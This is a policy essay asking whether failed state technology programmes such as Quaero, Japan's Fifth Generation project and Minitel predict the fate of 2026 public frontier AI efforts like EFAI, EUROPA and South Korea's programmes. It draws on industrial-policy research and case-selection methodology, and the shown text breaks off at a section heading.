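# What failed national champion technology programmes predict for public frontier AI models

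## National champion programmes and today's public AI models

A national champion programme is a state-backed effort to create or favour a domestic supplier of a technology in which foreign firms lead. Governments have run such programmes for aircraft, computers, telephone networks, chips and search engines. Allied countries can also share a champion, as several European states did with Airbus. Governments in Europe and Asia are now doing the same for artificial intelligence, where a few American companies build the strongest general-purpose models.

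The usual motive is fear of dependence. At a Paris conference in December 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence is most dangerous (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). British members of parliament have warned that their government "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*).

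Four other kinds of state action are similar to champion programmes. With research funding, the state pays for research without choosing who will sell any resulting products. For example, *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China* (Jones, 2025) describes the EU's RAISE institute as a €107 million hub that gives access to computing power, data, talent and money for using AI in science. In procurement, the state buys something for its own use, such as the AI tools for hospitals and other public services in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, sets rules for every supplier in a market, including foreign ones, but creates no new supplier. With a state stake, a government buys shares in a private firm that keeps its own managers and plans. *UK government launches £500m Sovereign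 AI fund* (National Technology) reports that Britain's sovereign AI fund chose the startup Callosum for its first equity investment.

The difference lies more in purpose than in method, and a government can use any of the four to build a champion. The British procurement scheme exists partly to help British startups grow. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets out an AI hardware plan that includes a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel chips from startups and British chip designers. The commitment is formally a purchase, but its purpose is to make sure that there is a British seller.

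Critics of the new spending on AI cite three older programmes as warnings. In 2005, when Google led the search market, the French and German governments announced Quaero, a project to build a European multimedia search engine. Germany left within two years to run its own programme, and France's remaining work produced research and some search components but no rival to Google. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers that reason by logical inference. It produced working prototypes, but they had almost no commercial buyers. Minitel was a system of small terminals, each with a screen and keyboard, that France's state telephone administration gave out free from the early 1980s. Subscribers could use them to look up numbers, book trains and use paid services over the telephone line.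 Millions of households used Minitel years before the web existed, and France Télécom closed it in 2012, long after the internet had overtaken it.

### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time, so a model can lose that status without getting any worse. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University in South Korea, making this point about his own government's plans: "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

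As of December 2026, the private American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer publishes their parameters (the numbers set during training). These models trail the American ones by some months. A government can therefore run a capable model on its own machines today without building one, provided it accepts the lag and the Chinese origin.

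Alwin Magimay, head of AI at the consultancy PA Consulting, told SC Media UK that businesses can gain considerable independence from open-weight models and domestic hosting. But he argued that while companies in another jurisdiction control the most capable models, a business has "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". Those who want a European or Korean frontier model mostly want strategic sovereignty.

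A public frontier model effort is a project that governments largely pay for or direct and that aims to build a frontier model. Several well-known projects meet only one of these two conditions, and having "frontier" in its name doesn't show that a project meets either. The public developer is the state-owned body, consortium or public-private venture that builds the model.

### The public projects of 2026

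The newest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), also called the European Future AI Lab. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026. The official announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes it as an open, non-profit research lab that combines public computing power with private investment.

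The founders put the first round of funding at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, including Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group behind Lidl, and AMD, an American chipmaker. If that pledge is part of the first billion, as it appears to be, companies are supplying most of the cash. The states' main contribution is computing time. They plan to give the lab 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI models), enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, this would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion in all, so the public contribution may well be larger than the private one when computing time is included.

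EFAI's planned legal form is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU structure through which member states jointly set up and run digital projects. The Commission has promised to speed up the consortium's approval. EFAI already has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

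Telecompaper described a joint lab that would work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, while the founders put somewhat more emphasis on long-term research. The heading over their plans in the Élysée announcement begins "Beyond Large Language Models", and they argue that the lab is needed because some research is too long-term for venture capital and takes more computing power and engineering than universities have. They also want to keep AI researchers in Europe, follow the rules of open science and help create a new generation of European startups. That last aim makes EFAI a champion programme as well as a research lab, though the champions would come out of it later.

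EFAI seems to have grown out of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission called the European Frontier AI Initiative. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed the plan's early priorities as reinforcement learning (training by reward), agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), physical AI (such as robotics) and world models (which predict how an environment will change). In *Frontier AI initiative*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations expected the plan to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI and the earlier initiative are the same project, it started at least eight months late.

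Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, is making a similar bet on the next kind of model, with less money and more teams. In July 2026 SPRIND (2026) named ten teams for its €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge. Only three are from Germany; the rest are from Britain, France, Switzerland and Italy. To qualify, a team had to propose an approach promising at least a tenfold improvement on an essential measure, such as energy use or the amount of data a model needs. Each team gets up to €3 million in the first stage. Up to six teams then get €8 million more each, and up to three finalists get a further €15.5 million each. SPRIND takes no shares in return.

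Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's challenges, defended the choice by saying that whoever copies what the leading labs did five years ago ends up five years behind. The €26.5 million a finalist receives in total would not pay for a frontier model, and the agency does not claim that it would. According to SPRIND's *Ten teams selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), the agency plans to help the three winners raise up to €1 billion each from public and private investors after the challenge ends in autumn 2028. Whether any of them becomes a frontier developer will depend mostly on those investors.

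The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge is for a model much closer to those that already lead. The European Commission sought one proposal for a model of at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform state-of-the-art systems. On 19 June 2026 it picked EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The model is to be open source and cover all 24 official EU languages. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes it as designed to perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

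The size requirement does little to secure that. Meta published the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model in July 2024, and that model is no longer at the frontier. The prize is also modest, at up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, for one year, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Domyn does at least have experience, as its earlier models include one with 263 billion parameters and one with 355 billion.

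South Korea has two overlapping programmes, which has caused some confusion. The older one, the national AI foundation model project, began in 2025 as a contest between domestic developers. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still in it, and the science ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. The project first aimed for about 95% of the performance of the leading global models, but officials have since lowered the target towards the level of widely used open-weight models. The second programme is now the one aiming for frontier performance, and the government plans to give it 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) from March 2027.

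Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, told the National Assembly that the two tracks serve different needs. He said the foundation models are for spreading AI through industry and the public sector, while the frontier programme is for responding to cybersecurity threats and working on problems that nobody could solve before. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told the newspaper he doubted the division would last, because companies and public bodies would probably switch to the frontier model once it existed. Lee reported that, as of October, the government was still weighing what to offer foundation-model finalists that join the new programme.

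Apertus often appears on lists of sovereign AI projects, though it does not aim at the frontier. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released this family of open models in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. The universities published the training data and methods along with the weights because they wanted a model that outsiders could inspect and build on, with good coverage of languages that commercial models neglect.

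The UK Sovereign AI Fund is a £500 million state venture fund. It buys stakes of up to £10 million in young British companies and offers each up to 1 million GPU hours, a hundredth of what EFAI expects every year. Foundation models are one of its five priority fields, but the fund looks for model designs that don't need the budgets of the largest technology firms, and its managers say Britain "does not need to build every model". EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reported that the fund had invested in three startups and signed computing agreements with six others. Britain is spending larger sums on hardware, including £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030.

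Sorted by who owns the model, who pays, who directs the work and who may use the result, the projects compare as follows.

| Project | Owner | Who pays | Who directs | Who may use it | Frontier aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Non-profit lab; EDIC planned | Companies in cash, states in computing time | States, Commission and companies together | Broad access under open science | Yes, through new kinds of model |
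| EUROPA (EU Grand Challenge) | Consortium under Domyn | EU, in computing time | The consortium, to the Commission's specification | Anyone | Yes |
| SPRIND challenge | Ten private teams | German state, later investors | The teams; a jury cuts the field | Each team decides | Yes, over a decade |
| South Korea, foundation models | Competing companies | State support for the companies | Science ministry sets targets | Industry and public sector | At first; now lower |
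| South Korea, frontier programme | Open as of October 2026 | State | Science ministry | Open as of October 2026 | Yes |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Mainly the Swiss state | The institutions | Anyone | No |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | Each startup | State and private investors | Each startup | Each startup decides | No |

South Korea's frontier programme most clearly fits the definition above of a public frontier model effort, because the state both funds it and sets its aim. EUROPA also qualifies, although the state provides only computing time and a specification. EFAI qualifies if the definition includes labs that hope to reach the frontier by a new route. SPRIND's challenge is better described as seed money for private labs that might reach the frontier.

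Of the current projects, only EFAI might put a frontier model in the hands of a body that states run jointly. Apertus is the most fully public project, but it does not try to match the leading models. EUROPA and the SPRIND teams aim for the frontier, but the state pays private builders who will own what they make. These differences matter for any comparison with the past, because the older programmes also varied in how much the state did itself. The French telephone administration ran Minitel itself, while Japan's ministry set up a research institute with engineers on loan from the computer makers. Quaero divided its money among companies and laboratories.

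Budgets also limit which programmes can build frontier models. CFG, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, wrote that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train frontier models, and that the cost of developing one grows 3.5-fold a year. South Korea's programme meets that threshold at the start. EFAI's first billion has to last for several years and pay for staff as well as research, which may be one reason its founders talk about new kinds of model and say little about matching current ones.

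### Three questions about safety and one about money

A public frontier model effort could affect the safety of AI in three ways, and the evidence on each is different.

Public and private developers may have different safety incentives, meaning what they gain or lose by working to prevent harm from their models. Private labs lose customers and investors if a rival releases a better model first. CFG argued that a public-private non-profit in Europe could escape this pressure to "release or perish" and spend its time making models more reliable. That prediction depends on governments not setting deadlines of their own.

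The second is through race dynamics, in which each developer's speed and caution depend on those of its rivals. Even a careful new public lab might give other developers a reason to hurry. Emmanuel Macron was speaking to European companies when he closed the Paris conference by saying that Europeans "want to win this race", but American and Chinese developers could also hear him.

The third is governance leverage, a government's ability to change what AI developers do, at home or abroad. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* gives an example of a country without it. British firms had begun to build on a foreign frontier model, then lost access overnight because of a decision in another country. The paper concludes that anyone who rents AI from abroad gives someone else the power to switch it off. A British model would have given those firms a fallback, but it is much less clear that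 owning one would have given the British government any influence over the foreign developer. Advocates of sovereign AI often treat these two benefits as one.

Economic return is a separate matter, covering the revenue, jobs, productivity and spillovers a programme yields relative to its cost. Hürriyet Daily News reported that when eight European companies pledged joint AI projects at the Paris conference, the French presidency estimated that the projects could raise European GDP by up to €150 billion a year by 2030–2035. Critics who cite Quaero or Minitel are usually disputing such forecasts, and they may be right to. But a lab can make its rivals hurry even if it never earns back its cost, and a champion may have become profitable by releasing models before testing them properly.

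## What counts as failure, and what a failed case can predict

A technology programme can fail in at least four ways. It can bring no economic return, miss its technical goals, produce something that works but that few people adopt, or have no strategic effect. A programme has no strategic effect if it leaves the sponsoring country as dependent on foreign suppliers as before and gives rival firms and governments no reason to change what they do. A public AI model's effects on safety, racing and government influence are all strategic. Strategic effects can also be unwelcome, as when a programme prompts its rivals to speed up.

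A programme can fail in one of these ways and succeed in another. The Fifth Generation project's prototypes worked but did not sell, while Minitel had plenty of users for years. In a 1991 newspaper interview, Michaud's *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen called the US government's photovoltaics programme a technical success, though it had not led to a large solar industry. Such an industry now exists, with most of its factories in China. Someone judging the programme today would rate it higher on adoption but might still see little return for the American taxpayers who paid for it.

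Programmes with a military purpose can have the opposite result. The US Air Force built its SAGE computer system in the 1950s to warn of Soviet bombers. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), SAGE pioneered real-time computing and core memory, an early form of working memory, and both spread quickly through the young computer industry as a commercial by-product of the military work.

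Whether a programme failed also depends on which goal it is judged against. Manak (2024) complained in *The Curse of Nostalgia* that recent American subsidies are meant to save the climate, create jobs and compete with China all at once, so nobody can say what success would be. Early estimates credited the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, with 115,000 new jobs, about as many as the American economy was adding every two weeks. That is feeble for a jobs programme, but the number of jobs hardly matters if the purpose is to have chips during a war over Taiwan.

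### The argument from past failures

Critics who cite the old programmes against public AI labs rely on an argument with four steps:

1. Past national champion programmes failed.
2. A public AI lab is a national champion programme.
3. So the lab will fail.
4. So it cannot make AI safer or give governments influence over the people who build it.

An essay by Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a technology investor, nearly makes the first three. It treats Quaero as the archetype of a confused government project and calls a state-built language model "a more expensive chatbot equivalent of Quaero". The essay does not discuss safety, and it accepts that a state can have good strategic reasons to invest. Two of its five tests for public spending are how likely a foreign supplier is to cut off access and whether the domestic substitute would really be independent. Writers rarely state the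 step from an unprofitable lab to a useless one.

That step is invalid as it stands because it uses "fail" in two senses. In the old cases the word mostly means losing money or lacking customers, but in the conclusion it means having no effect on how other developers behave or on what governments know and can demand. The first kind of failure implies the second only if influence depends on commercial success.

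Several kinds of influence don't depend on commercial success. Rivals can react to an announcement years before anyone knows whether the product will sell, and several governments started their own computing programmes while the Fifth Generation project was still young. A lab with five years of promised computing time, which EFAI expects to have, could publish safety research without selling anything, though it would have to persuade its funders to renew. A government that employs people who have trained large models can also check more of what private developers tell it, and for this the lab has to be technically good but doesn't need customers.

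Cohen gave Michaud a similar example from nuclear power. The US government wanted control over the technology partly to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and a reactor programme could in principle serve that aim while losing money. Cohen described the government's motive but did not say how well the policy had worked.

Other kinds of influence depend on adoption. A government that hopes to spread safety standards through the terms on which it offers its own model needs businesses to choose that model. A product that nobody chose would be a relevant warning, and the critics' conclusion would hold for that part of the plan.

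Most current public AI labs are national champion programmes, but the label is less informative than it seems. It covers a protected steel mill, a subsidy to one favoured firm and a contest between ten research teams. If these have very different records, the average record of champions is a poor guide to any one of them.

### What economists have found about returns

In November 2021 the economists Gary Clyde Hufbauer and Euijin Jung published a scorecard of American industrial policy from 1970 to 2020. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from a Half Century of US Industrial Policies* (2021) describes it. They chose 18 episodes of three types, which were trade measures, subsidies to particular firms, and research funding meant to advance a technology. They graded each episode from A+ to D on whether the industry became competitive internationally or at least nationally, whether the policy saved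 jobs at a cost per job no higher than the workers' wages, and whether government helped advance the technological frontier.

Steel earned a D on all three. The industry exported about 8% of its output in 2019, roughly the same share as in 1970, and still relied on protection. The Trump administration's tariffs cost steel users about $900,000 a year for each job saved, in an industry where the average wage was $59,000.

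Research programmes did far better. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, had the outstanding record among the 18 episodes, and Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines, also scored highly. Designating a single firm to advance a technology gave inconsistent results. *Making US Industrial Policy Effective*, an interview with Hufbauer and Jung about the study, reports that officials trying to advance a particular frontier did best when they offered loans, grants or purchase contracts to several competing firms. In about half of the episodes, the cost per job saved or created was below the prevailing wage, but that calculation leaves out jobs lost in industries that had to pay more for their inputs.

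The grades are two people's judgements, and DARPA is an agency that has funded many projects, so its grade is hard to compare with that of a single programme. Manak sees the results as mixed and as a reason for caution. The differences between types of policy are more useful for assessing public AI projects. SPRIND's challenge, with its ten teams and staged cuts, resembles the policies that scored well. A single European lab has less in common with them, although its research aims count in its favour.

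An older study, *The Technology Pork Barrel* by Cohen, Noll and Banks, found a worse record. It gives detailed histories of six American federal programmes, three in aerospace (communications satellites, the space shuttle and a supersonic airliner) and three in energy (photovoltaics, synthetic fuels and the breeder reactor). Only the satellites were worth their cost. If photovoltaics is counted as a technical success, four failures remain, but Cohen told Michaud that losing money was not why she called them failures. In her view, a government that funds a new technology is buying information about whether it will work, and the government fails when it gets bad news and carries on.

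The breeder reactor is her clearest case. A breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, which seemed valuable in the 1960s, when planners expected electricity demand to grow fast and uranium to run short. By 1975 neither expectation held. The government still kept trying to build the Clinch River demonstration reactor in Tennessee for another eight years, and cut research on breeders to pay for it. Subcontracts across the country had won the project support in Congress. Synthetic fuels also failed. The Cato Institute, which opposes such spending on principle, put the waste at $3 billion and quoted Cohen and Noll's finding that even the official studies had forecast net losses in the billions.

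One success in six is a poor record, but these were large, politically prominent projects, so the figure doesn't measure the success rate of government technology spending in general.

Until recently, economists who looked for a general answer mostly compared industries and asked whether the subsidised ones had grown faster. They usually had not. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, show with a small model why this comparison cannot settle the matter. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be the size of the market failure in an industry, which is larger the more of the benefit goes to people other than the investing firm. Let A be the industry's potential and s the subsidy, also between 0 and 1. The industry's performance is then

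g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

The last term is the cost of running the subsidy. It rises faster as the subsidy grows, and φ is higher for less capable governments. A government that cares only about performance raises the subsidy until the cost of a further increase equals the gain. Industries with bigger market failures therefore get bigger subsidies, but they still do worse than industries with smaller ones because fully correcting the failure would cost too much.

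Suppose that A is 1 and the subsidy costs s²/2, so the best subsidy equals θ. An industry with a market failure of 0.2 gets a subsidy of 0.2 and performs at 0.82. An industry with a market failure of 0.6 gets a subsidy of 0.6 and performs at 0.58, up from the 0.40 it would have reached without one. Someone who compared only the two industries' subsidies and performance would wrongly conclude that subsidies do harm. A corrupt government that gives the most to its friends would produce the same pattern, so we cannot use the data to tell good policy from bad.

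Newer studies look for policy changes made for reasons unrelated to an industry's performance. Lane (2025) studied South Korea's drive to build up heavy and chemical industries between 1973 and 1979, which President Park Chung-hee began so that the country could make its own weapons. Private investors and the World Bank had declined to fund such projects, so probably few people thought them promising. According to Juhász and colleagues' summary, the targeted industries raised output and productivity, Korea became a stronger exporter of their products, and the industries that bought from them also gained. Venugopalan, writing on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, reports a World Bank estimate that the drive left the country's GDP about 3% larger in the long run, although the Bank had judged the costs prohibitive in a 1993 report.

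Large public research efforts also had lasting local effects. NASA received 0.7% of American GDP in the mid-1960s, and one study reviewed by Juhász and colleagues found that manufacturing grew where the Apollo programme spent its money, both during the programme and afterwards. Research contracts during the Second World War shaped where Americans invented things for decades, but that effect came entirely from the 5% of local clusters that had been the most inventive before the war. A government that hopes to create an AI industry where there is little to build on should not expect the same effect.

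Juhász and colleagues are more favourable to industrial policy than most economists used to be, but they distinguish effective policies from successful ones. A policy is effective if it moves its target, such as investment in steel. It succeeds only if that investment also corrects a real market failure without doing too much damage elsewhere. Most of the new studies test for effectiveness. Korea may also be unusual, since a comparison of steel policies across countries found that steel-buying industries in developing countries became worse exporters.

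They also argue that a sensible government should expect some of its ventures to fail, as any investor does. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to both Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt, and Tesla, which survived partly because of the guarantee. A critic who cites only Solyndra leaves out Tesla. On this view, a government needs to be able to drop failing ventures, but the US government kept backing Solyndra long after the company had stopped being viable.

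The World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* (2026) agrees about dropping failures but warns that automatic end dates can end a programme before its benefits arrive. It recommends extending support only where there is evidence of improvement. The OECD's *Are industrial policy instruments effective?* finds good support for well-designed incentives open to firms in general, but limited and inconclusive evidence on the targeted measures that governments increasingly prefer. Economist Timothy Taylor writes in *Industrial Policy* (2026), on his blog Conversable Economist, that he tries to keep an open mind but leans "to the cynical side".

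Many past champions failed, particularly those that protected old industries or could not stop a project once it had gone wrong. But some attempts to build an industry from very little have worked, and public research programmes have a much better record.

### Why these studies cannot answer the other questions

None of this research measures whether a programme made developers more careful, changed the pace of a race or gave a government influence over private firms. Hufbauer and Jung's question about the technological frontier comes closest, but a programme could score well on it by speeding up a race. Operation Warp Speed scored well because it delivered vaccines sooner. A public AI programme that delivered stronger models sooner would score just as well, though people who fear a race would count that against it.

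The newer studies are also limited by their design. Researchers measure the effect of Apollo by comparing American counties that received a lot of money with counties that received little. If Apollo also changed what the Soviet Union did, that change affected every county, so the comparison cancels it out, however good the local data are.

Korea's programme originally had a military purpose, but the studies report its effects on output, exports and productivity, which don't show whether the country became safer from attack. Juhász and colleagues ask how to count the security benefits of an industry such as shipbuilding, but don't offer an answer. The National Research Council does list help with government missions among the benefits of American computing research. Its examples include designing nuclear weapons and controlling spacecraft, which the state does for itself, so they reveal little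 about the state's power over a private developer.

### How critics chose the three cases

Even on economic returns, the three famous cases are weak evidence, because people remember them because they failed. Political scientists call choosing cases by their result "selecting on the outcome". Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, used research on economic growth to demonstrate the problem. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing countries, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, and noticed that all of them tightly controlled their trade unions. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

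Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among a few East Asian countries, higher repression went with faster growth and accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in it. In a much wider sample, which included slow-growing countries, the relationship was slightly negative and accounted for 7%. Many poor countries had repressed their workers and stayed poor, but earlier studies had overlooked them.

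The same problem affects the inference from three failed champions to a fourth. Imagine someone who has no idea how often such programmes succeed and treats every success rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Their expected success rate is 1/2. They then draw three programmes at random and find that all three failed. The chance of this is (1 − p)³, so high success rates now look much less plausible. Weighting each rate by that chance gives a new expected success rate of

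∫p(1 − p)³dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)³dp = (1/20) ÷ (1/4) = 1/5

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Three failures in a random sample are substantial evidence.

A critic who goes looking for three failures will find them whether the success rate is 20% or 80%, if there have been enough programmes. Because finding them is equally likely at every success rate, it isn't evidence for any particular rate, and the expected success rate stays at 1/2.

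Real critics are probably somewhere between the two. If they are ten times as likely to cite a failure as a success, the same calculation gives an expected success rate of about 0.37, which is worse than even odds but far from a forecast of failure. The calculation also assumes that all three cases failed, which is doubtful for Minitel.

Supporters choose their examples too. Jacques Chirac, then president of France, promoted Quaero by comparing it to the "magnificent success of Airbus", according to Air Street Press. His one example, chosen for a speech, is no better as evidence than the three failures an investor chose for an essay.

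Choosing cases at random would not make so small a sample reliable. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that very small random samples have serious problems of their own. Even if half of all champion programmes succeeded, three randomly chosen cases would all be failures one time in eight. Larger counts exist, but they were made for other purposes. Juhász and colleagues describe one that used a language model to identify 1,568 industrial policy measures that governments introduced in 2022. It doesn't record how the measures turned out, and it counts a subsidy to one firm the same as a plan for a whole sector.

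The problem may be worse for government influence. Collier and Mahoney's *Selection Bias in Qualitative Research* discusses a dispute over studies of military deterrence. Achen and Snidal had objected that the case studies dealt almost entirely with crises, in which deterrence had already broken down. When a threat works, there is often no crisis for historians to write about. Influence over AI developers could be just as hard to see. A company that drops a risky plan because it expects a government to object may never tell anyone the plan existed.

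### What a failed case can still teach

In *Designing Social Inquiry*, a standard textbook on research design, King, Keohane and Verba held that researchers can learn nothing about the causes of an outcome from a study in which every case has that outcome. They advised researchers to avoid such studies.

Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far. A close study of failures can reveal causes that nobody had thought of. It can also rule out some explanations, since a factor missing from one failure cannot be necessary for failing. The researcher can also ask what would probably have happened if one decision had gone differently. Cohen's account of Clinch River is useful in this way because it explains, step by step, how the project continued after the reasons for it had gone. That explanation would be just as informative if every other reactor programme had succeeded.

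This is a good reply, and it is the reason to keep studying Quaero, the Fifth Generation project and Minitel. But it supports a claim about how something can happen, and critics often want to make a claim about how frequently it does. Collier and Mahoney point out that examining a case in more detail does not make it more typical. They add that people who discover a cause in an extreme case tend to overestimate how much it matters elsewhere.

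A lesson from an old programme is therefore worth carrying over to public AI models only after three questions about the mechanism behind it:

1. Did the mechanism operate in the old case?
2. Is it present in frontier AI?
3. Did successful programmes show it too?

Explaining why a project failed requires evidence of what people decided and when, because a plausible story is easy to write afterwards. Applying that explanation to AI needs particular care where the technology differs. A reactor takes many years to build, while an AI developer can train a new model and see the results within months, so problems should at least become apparent sooner.

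The third has different uses for different lessons. Air Street argues that splitting a project between countries and organisations multiplies the ways it can go wrong, and Quaero did split within two years. EFAI is also divided between countries, with seven founding states. But several states shared Airbus too, and it succeeded. Division between countries can't be enough to make a project fail, so a critic of EFAI would have to find a more specific problem, such as partners who want different products.

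The Clinch River reactor is a more useful warning because contracts spread across many districts protected it from cancellation. A lab with sites or suppliers in seven countries could gain the same protection. SPRIND's challenge is less exposed to this risk because a jury removes teams at each stage. Successful programmes can also be slow to stop failing projects. The Department of Energy was slow to abandon Solyndra, but it had also backed Tesla. A government can survive such a delay when the failing project is one of several, but the delay is much more dangerous when it has put everything into one.

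A lesson about a side effect, such as a response from foreign governments, is stronger if the effect also follows successful programmes. The Soviet satellite Sputnik worked, and the United States responded with the space programme that reached the moon. Foreign governments also responded to the Fifth Generation project, which later disappointed its sponsors. If governments respond to successful and unsuccessful programmes alike, a forecast that a public AI lab will lose money is no reason to assume its rivals will ignore it.

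## Quaero and the difficulty of reaching a moving frontier

Quaero has the most in common with a European AI lab of the three programmes that critics cite. Governments and companies from two countries tried to catch up with an American software firm that was far ahead and still improving. They failed, and some of the reasons apply to public AI models, though not always in the way critics suppose.

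### What France and Germany wanted to build

Quaero, Latin for "I seek", came out of a task force on economic cooperation that the French and German economics ministers set up in October 2004. Chirac and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, announced the project in April 2005. A year later Google had about 85% of the search market, according to DW's *Europe's Quaero Project Aims to Challenge Google* (2006).

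The Economist's *Attack of the Eurogoogle* (2006) explains that Quaero would let users search with a picture or a sound as well as words. Software would pick out the shapes and colours in a picture and look for similar ones. Other programs would transcribe speeches and radio broadcasts and translate them into several European languages, so that people could find a recording by the words spoken in it. At the time, Google could find images and recordings only through the text attached to them. The French government set up an Agency for Industrial Innovation, largely to oversee Quaero, with €1.7 billion for all its projects. The Economist thought the engine might be online by the end of 2006.

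O'Brien (2006), in *Europeans weigh plan on Google challenge*, reported in January that Quaero's organisers were still negotiating its cost, which participants put at €1 billion to €2 billion over five years, and how much of it governments would pay. The European Commission had warned France that a project with only public money would break EU subsidy rules. Germany's economics ministry said it had no official consortium yet. Chirac nevertheless promised that month that "we will launch a European search engine".

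### Why Germany left

In March 2006, one of Quaero's coordinators told The Economist that the new German chancellor, Angela Merkel, was even more committed to the project than Schröder had been, but her government pulled out that December.

Accounts differ on why Germany quit Quaero. In Kellblog's *Quaero* (2007), a French participant said the French wanted an engine for sound and video while the Germans wanted a better text-based one. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that France wanted a search engine for the public, while Germany wanted only the underlying technologies, for companies and public bodies. A German ministry spokesperson supported this second version in Mail & Guardian's *Germans snub France and quit rival to Google* (2007): "The French wanted a search engine. We wanted something else." The ministry also doubted that Quaero could ever challenge Google. The buziaulane blog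 post *BPN 1035 EC authorises aid QUAERO* (2008) blamed the project managers from Thomson, the French electronics group, and Bertelsmann, the German media group, who could not work together.

Germany's programme, Theseus, casts some doubt on the ministry's account. In DW's *Taking on Google* (2006), a ministry spokesman said that Theseus would not develop a search engine. Seven months later the Commission approved €120 million of German aid for it, and CORDIS's *EU clears state aid for German multimedia search engine project* described it as an attempt to build the world's most advanced multimedia search engine. The French had wanted something close to that all along. The two sides may have disagreed less about technology than about who would lead and who the customers would be.

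According to DW's *Competition for Google?* (2007), Theseus had 22 partners, which were to contribute €90 million of their own. The German government paid large companies such as SAP and Siemens first, as "icebreakers", and planned to support smaller firms once there were results to build on.

### What Quaero produced

In March 2008, nearly three years after the announcement, the European Commission (2008) allowed France to give Quaero €99 million. Thomson and 22 partners were to contribute a similar amount, bringing the total to €199 million over five years. Even with Theseus included, the total was about €410 million, less than half the lowest figure that participants had given O'Brien.

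The goal had also shrunk, and Thomson now planned to sell to network operators, content distributors and film studios. Opinions Libres's *Les faux semblants de Quaero* (2008) complained that people had mistaken the programme for a French search engine built from scratch, and *Retour sur Quaero* (2010) blamed the media for presenting a research programme as a "Google killer". Both describe the later programme accurately, but the French president had promised a search engine.

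As research, Quaero did reasonably well. Worldcrunch's *Quaero, Europe's answer to Google, still searching for results* counted 20 patent applications and nearly 300 scientific publications after almost three years. Exalead, a French search company, built Voxalead, which finds the moment in a recording when someone says a given word. Exalead sold the tool to a Saudi university, and the Élysée and the television channel France 24 used it on their websites. Radio France used software from another partner, Yacast, to measure how long politicians spoke on air. It is hard to say how much of this the companies would have developed without the aid, and none of it competed with Google's main product.

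The programme ended on 31 December 2013, a year later than the date in *QUAERO*, a project page from IRIT, one of the French laboratories involved. By then Google's spending had grown much larger. Quaero's total budget was worth about $305 million at the exchange rate in DW's *I Search, Therefore I Am* (2008). The table compares this with Google's research and development costs. The 2005 figure comes from O'Brien, the 2009 and 2010 figures from Google's *Form 10-Q* (2010), and the 2013 figure from Google's *Annual Report on Form 10-K*.

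| Period | Google's research and development | Time Google took to spend $305 million |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2005 | $327 million | 255 days |
| January–September 2009 | $2,107 million | 40 days |
| January–September 2010 | $2,711 million | 31 days |
| All of 2013 | $7,137 million | 16 days |

Google's research covered much more than search, so the table overstates the gap in search alone. But it leaves out spending on machines. Google's *Form 10-K* for 2010 shows capital spending of about $5.4 billion over three years, excluding the $1.8 billion it paid for an office building in New York. Quaero had about 300 researchers and engineers, so its budget came to about €130,000 a year for each, which can't have left much for data centres.

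### Aiming at a rival that keeps improving

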